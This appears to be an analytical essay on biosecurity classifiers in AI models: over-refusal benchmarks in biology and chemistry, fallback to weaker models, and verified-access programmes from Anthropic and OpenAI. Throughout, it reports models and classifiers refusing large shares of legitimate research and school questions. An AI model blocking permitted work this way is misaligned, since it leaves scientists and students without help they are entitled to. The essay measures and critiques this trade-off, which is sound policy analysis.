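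The choice of subject probably explains much of this. RefusalBench consists almost entirely of protein-design tasks, while BioTIER's harmless list has only six questions on protein engineering. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of those six and Opus 4.7 refused two, far above their rates for other ordinary biology. Fable 5's refusal rates on medical benchmarks also depended on the material, ranging from 0% to 99%. The two teams may also have accessed some models through different services, which can add their own filters.

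A researcher can't assume that a model's published over-refusal rate applies to their own field. A developer could make its safeguards look precise by choosing a favorable benchmark.

Despite their disagreements, both comparisons found high over-refusal in every model that refused more than 90% of the high-risk or dual-use material. Wintermute and colleagues saw a similar pattern among AI agents, where those that refused more concealed hazards also refused more routine work. By mid-2026, nobody had demonstrated a system that avoided this tradeoff on these tests, though the results don't prove that one is impossible.

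### Real users, persistent attackers and separate classifiers

Experts wrote the BioTIER questions to cover a range of risks, and Weidener and colleagues made theirs by filling templates with entries from protein databases, so neither list is a sample of what people ask. A 24% refusal rate on one of these lists doesn't mean that biologists have a quarter of their questions refused.

Both tests also send each question on its own, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past the safeguards. The 96.4% figure for Sonnet 4.6 therefore measures recall only against people who ask plainly and don't try again. Simply repeating a question can change the result. In BioTIER, all 52 models refused the same ten high-risk questions in at least seven of ten runs, but only four in all ten. The models' ranking might also change under a sustained attack.

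The tests can't reliably separate the classifier's effect from the model's either. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 prompts with four versions of the system prompt, the background instruction that tells a model what role to play. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A classifier outside the model that ignores the system prompt would produce that kind of stability. The Claude models' refusals were also uniform in the main test, where 99.8% gave the same general reason, a safety policy.

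This suggests that Anthropic's classifiers cause most of the refusals, but it doesn't show how the models would behave without them. Mahato's figures for provider refusals, about a third of legitimate questions for two Claude models, have the same limitation. A developer could find out by running either benchmark twice, once with the classifier switched off. The difference would show how many harmful requests, and how many legitimate ones, the classifier blocks that the model wouldn't have refused on its own.

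### Chemistry

There is much less evidence for chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) comes closest to the biology comparisons. Its refusal test, SynthRefusal, asks models for help making particular molecules, including controlled substances and designer drugs. The score is the geometric mean of the share of restricted requests a model refuses and the share of permitted requests it answers, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give it.

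If a model reveals some of the relevant chemistry before it refuses or the provider cuts it off, *onepot-Bench 0* labels the reply a partial disclosure and leaves it out of the refusal rate. A classifier that often interrupts answers too late could therefore look better than it is, unless readers also check the number of partial disclosures.

*SafeMol* (2026) defines a model's over-refusal rate as how often it declines, for safety reasons, chemistry requests that the benchmark classes as allowed. Wrong answers don't count as over-refusals, and neither do full answers with a safety reminder. This separates excessive caution from a lack of chemical knowledge, although a chemist would find a wrong answer no more useful than a refusal.

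Older work mostly measured how models handle harmful requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with how often they refused harmful chemistry requests, and found that most of the knowledgeable models refused less than 40%. It did not compare refusals of harmless requests. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, a collection of more than 30,000 test items, but calls the benchmark's findings provisional because they had not been peer reviewed. Weidener and colleagues mention a small earlier test on controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions and a Mistral model tried to answer them all.

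The clearest measurement of a chemistry classifier's false positives is still Anthropic's from 2025, when its chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 26% of a set of advanced exam questions. Newer models don't always come with new measurements of this kind. Reflection AI tested Beam's refusals in biology with BioTIER, but its chemical weapons assessment relies on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which doesn't measure how often Beam refuses dangerous requests or chemistry homework.

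## Fallback models and verified access as ways to loosen the trade-off

A developer that can't make its classifier more accurate can still reduce the harm from its mistakes. Fallback sends a blocked request to a weaker model, so a legitimate user still gets an answer. Verified access loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, so the developer can answer a verified user's request and still block the same request from someone unverified.

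### When a weaker answer is good enough

How much a user loses through fallback depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the task. Figures that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 give a rough idea. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many subjects, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, and Opus 5, which takes over its blocked biology requests, scored 56.6%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, the scores were 52.6% and 29.0%. Opus 5 scored 93% as high as Fable 5.1 on the exam but only 55% as high on the research tasks.

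Neither test is limited to biology. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, so Opus 5 did any biology tasks that the classifier blocked. The real difference between the models may therefore be larger than the measured one.

When a fallback model answers, a student asking how cells produce energy loses almost nothing, but a team designing a new drug may lose much of the help it wanted.

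The cost rule for choosing a threshold assumed that a block gives an attacker nothing. With fallback, the attacker gets the weaker model's answer too. Let *a* be the share of the stronger model's help that a legitimate user loses, and *b* the share of the harm that the switch prevents. Sending the request to the weaker model is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *a* × c_FP < *p* × *b* × c_FN

When harmful requests are rare, the best threshold is about *a*/*b* times what it would be if every block meant a refusal. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the attacker has a difficult problem and loses half the help with it, whatever kind of question the request imitates.

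| What the request looks like | Help a legitimate user loses | Harm prevented | Threshold compared with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school question | 5% | 50% | One tenth |
| Routine data analysis | 25% | 50% | One half |
| Difficult protein design | 50% | 50% | The same |

The developer can block school questions far more readily, because the safety margin does so little harm to honest users. For difficult protein design, fallback halves the harm a wrong block does to the researcher, but it also halves the harm from an attacker that a correct block prevents, so the developer has no reason to move the threshold.

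Opus 5's narrower biology classifiers let it answer many of the dual-use questions it receives as a fallback model while still blocking the most dangerous ones.

Fallback can cause problems for automated research even when the weaker model does the job well. A laboratory that sends 10,000 records to Fable may get results from two different models, and it can't treat them as one experiment unless its software records which model produced each result. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, points out that if a developer has not switched fallback on, Anthropic's system returns a refusal with the standard web code for a successful request. Software that checks only that code could count the refusal as an answer.

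### What vetting adds to the text

Verified access changes the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones about professional virology, and that missing a harmful request is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. Under that weighting, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The average request has about a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is ten times the threshold.

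Now suppose the developer vets its users. The people who pass send 600,000 of the legitimate requests and two of the harmful ones. The other legitimate users don't apply or don't qualify. The table shows the results when the developer sets the best threshold for each group, using a classifier with a gap of 3, measured as in the earlier ROC example.

| Group | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests | Chance that a request is harmful | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
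|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without vetting | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 232,000 (23%) | 98.8 |
| Verified users | 600,000 | 2 | 1 in 300,000 | 19,000 (3%) | 1.7 |
| Unverified users | 400,000 | 98 | 1 in 4,100 | 133,000 (33%) | 97.5 |

Vetting reduces wrong blocks by about a third, from 232,000 to 152,000, and the classifier catches slightly more harmful requests than before. Both improvements come from the developer learning things about its users that were not in their requests, rather than from a better classifier.

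Only verified users benefit. The classifier now blocks a verified user's request only if its text is at least three times as typical of attackers as of legitimate users. For unverified users, the share of legitimate requests blocked rises from 23% to 33%, because vetting has moved many honest people out of that group and left nearly all the attackers in it. If the developer kept the old threshold for unverified users, the classifier would make about 40,000 fewer wrong blocks and catch 0.6 fewer harmful requests.

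These results are probably too favourable. The example assumes that the classifier separates harmful and legitimate requests equally well in both groups, but researchers who qualify for access tend to ask advanced questions, which look more like those of a sophisticated attacker.

Verified access could also help a developer close coverage gaps. A developer might leave a dangerous subject off the restricted list because too many scientists ask about it. Adding that subject does less harm if most of the professionals who work on it can still get answers.

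### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. When the programme began, its most capable model was Mythos 5.1, which participants can use for professional research and development in the life sciences. All the safeguards for other subjects, such as hacking, stay on.

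Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. On 27 August 2026, eleven weeks after launching Fable 5 with the broad biology block, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad. The announcement does not say how many participants Anthropic had admitted.

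IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only at the time. On its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic offers to notify people if their organisation "may be eligible". The wording suggests that Anthropic vets organisations as well as individuals, and a researcher without an organisation may have nothing to enter.

Anthropic says that a classifier block does not by itself indicate a violation, and that people with certain dual-use needs may apply to a verification programme. This policy is sensible because few blocked requests come from real attackers.

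### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution asks its account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, and how the institution plans to use the models.

Participants in OpenAI's programme get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, applies its normal usage policies and monitors participants closely for abuse. Its description of the programme doesn't include the number of institutions admitted.

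The two programmes rely on similar information about users, but OpenAI tells applicants more about what it looks for. A university could use OpenAI's list to prepare, for example by documenting its biosafety procedures, but it wouldn't know how much each item counts or what standard it has to meet.

### The case for several tiers

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published a broader plan for deciding who should have access to what. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) addresses specialised systems trained on biological data, such as those that predict protein structures, but much of its reasoning also applies to general chatbots.

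Carter and Butchello argue that checking users makes misuse less likely and makes other protections possible. A developer that publishes a model's code, training data and weights can't monitor how people use it, stop them from removing its safeguards or take it back. A developer that hosts the model itself and offers it through an API can do all three.

The framework's two principles are that access should depend on how dangerous a tool is and that security should not shut out people with legitimate uses. It sorts tools into four levels of risk. Only tools at the lowest level would be completely open. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks at higher levels. A developer that offers a tool only through an API could use the checks for a lower level, because it keeps some control over what users do.

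Biologists already accept checks of this kind. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, through an API, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights.

Carter and Butchello developed the framework from six case-study interviews, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. It is a reasoned proposal that people in the field helped shape, and it does not measure how well vetting keeps attackers out or how many honest users vetting turns away.

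Anthropic and OpenAI match access to risk. Both answer ordinary biology questions from anyone, reserve help with some dual-use research for vetted users, and block the most dangerous material even for them. SecureBio's BioTIER test divides its questions in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their models on computers they control, so they can monitor vetted users and withdraw access.

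Verified access programmes do less to include everyone with a legitimate use. Carter and Butchello want criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied, and that work for researchers in varied circumstances. OpenAI requires a service agreement, but a commercial relationship is weak evidence that a laboratory is safe. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, which may make vetting easier and satisfy the government, but most of the world's biologists work elsewhere.

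The programmes also leave a large gap between public and verified access. A developer could add a tier between them with a light check, such as an institutional email address. If, for example, 95% of legitimate users and 30% of attackers could pass it, the odds that a request from this tier is harmful would be about a third of the odds for everyone. That reduction would be far too small for the most dangerous virology, but it might justify answering a student's question about a laboratory method that the public classifier blocks.

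### People who cannot qualify

Students, independent researchers and staff at poorer institutions may have good reasons to ask dual-use questions but lack a biosafety committee, legal department or contract with an AI developer. If they can't join a verified-access programme, they remain among the unverified users, for whom the probability of harm is higher and the case for blocking is stronger.

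Lower prices don't solve this access problem. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, and credits worth up to $50,000 for individual research projects. Recipients working in biology still had to use Opus-class models. The credits come from Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which screens proposals for biosecurity and considers applicants' credentials, but Anthropic says it can't give participants access to nonpublic models. A laboratory in a poor country could therefore pass the programme's biosecurity screening, receive free use of Claude and still be unable to use the model that a US drug company can.

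The discounted plan suggests a way to include students. The head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory applies and, once Anthropic has verified them, can add the laboratory's other researchers. If Anthropic used the same method for Mythos, a doctoral student could get access through a supervisor who took responsibility for how the student used it. An amateur or independent scientist would still need someone to vouch for them.

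The developers have given only general replies. Anthropic says it plans to expand its programme to the broader life sciences community. OpenAI calls its approach conservative and believes trusted access balances safety with responsible progress. Neither company explains in its reply what an honest researcher without an institution should do.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting can establish that a person works at a laboratory, but not what that person intends. The accounts that Anthropic blocked in September belonged to "working scientists", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days and could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. Their qualifications would have helped them pass any check of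 professional standing.

Other checks might have stopped them, because people hiding their location and the purpose of their research would have had trouble joining a programme that is limited to US organisations and examines the proposed project. A scientist at an eligible institution with a plausible project would be much harder to detect.

The benefit of vetting depends heavily on how well it keeps out people who would make harmful requests. In the virology example, verified users sent two of the 100 harmful requests. If they sent 20, the chance that a verified user's request is harmful would rise from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 30,000. The best threshold would then block 14% of their legitimate requests instead of 3%, so verified users would lose much of the advantage of joining.

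An attacker can also steal an account or persuade its owner to share it. A programme with 5,000 members would average five compromised accounts a year if each account had a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of being taken over. The developer can reduce the damage by limiting each project to the subjects it needs, watching for sudden changes in an account's queries, and requiring a fresh login for sensitive work. These measures take effort to run, and some would interrupt honest researchers.

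Developers also have to keep track of whom they have exempted. The lapse that Constantin reported involved contractors, not members of the verification programme, but it shows how much traffic can go unscreened when a safeguard leaves out an entire group of people.

Monitoring is the main protection against a vetted user who turns out to be dangerous, and Anthropic plans to let customers do more of it. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, customers store their own data and, by default, carry out any human review of suspicious activity. If verified laboratories use this system, the reviewers will be staff who understand the research better than Anthropic's reviewers would. But a laboratory may be reluctant to report a colleague, and in a small laboratory the reviewer could be the person under suspicion.

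### Access during an outbreak

Vetting takes time, and an outbreak can grow quickly while an application is under review. In the hantavirus outbreak, a two-week review would have been too slow to help the early response, even if the applicant were a government agency with a clearly legitimate purpose.

Developers could avoid most of this delay by enrolling public-health agencies and diagnostic laboratories before they need access. The programme would have to include organisations abroad, because the laboratory that first identifies the virus in an outbreak may be in a country that the programme doesn't yet cover.

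A developer could also loosen the safeguards temporarily. If wrongly blocking a question about the outbreak virus does 100 times as much harm as usual, then under the cost rule the threshold for those questions should rise by about the same factor. Raising it for everyone would also help attackers. Provisional access for named institutions, with staff reviewing their use daily, would give responders most of the benefit while loosening the safeguards for far fewer people.

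### Who decides, and who keeps complaining

The companies that run these programmes also have commercial interests in biology. Anthropic announced in June that it intended to start drug programmes, and it has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic says it will concentrate on diseases that traditional companies don't find financially attractive, which should limit direct competition. Still, it could end up asking a rival's scientists what they want to use its best model for, and then deciding whether to give them access.

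Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said the company is "always balancing" the benefits of faster drug development against the risks of misuse. That explains in general why Anthropic restricts access, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. An independent body that vetted researchers for several developers could reduce the conflict and would save laboratories from applying to each company separately. Government involvement in Anthropic's programme provides some outside scrutiny, though it may make foreign researchers' access depend on US policy.

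A programme for professionals could weaken the pressure on developers to reduce false positives for everyone else. Once drug companies and major universities have access, the remaining complaints come from customers with much less influence.

The evidence so far doesn't support this for elementary questions. Anthropic made its large reduction in biology blocks in August, while it was setting up the programme, and Help Net Security reported a further fall for Fable 5.2 in November, after the first participants had joined. There are many ordinary users, and school and health questions are the easiest for a classifier to distinguish from an attacker's.

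The objection has more force for research that falls between classroom work and the work of a large laboratory. When Anthropic explained in September that Fable 5.1 would keep sending life sciences research to Opus models, it pointed professionals to the verification programme. A small laboratory that can't join has to wait for Anthropic to admit it or narrow the rules, and influential laboratories that join have less reason to press for narrower rules. Developers could reveal any loss of pressure by publishing separate false-positive rates for unverified researchers, the number of verification applications received, accepted and rejected, and how long each decision takes.
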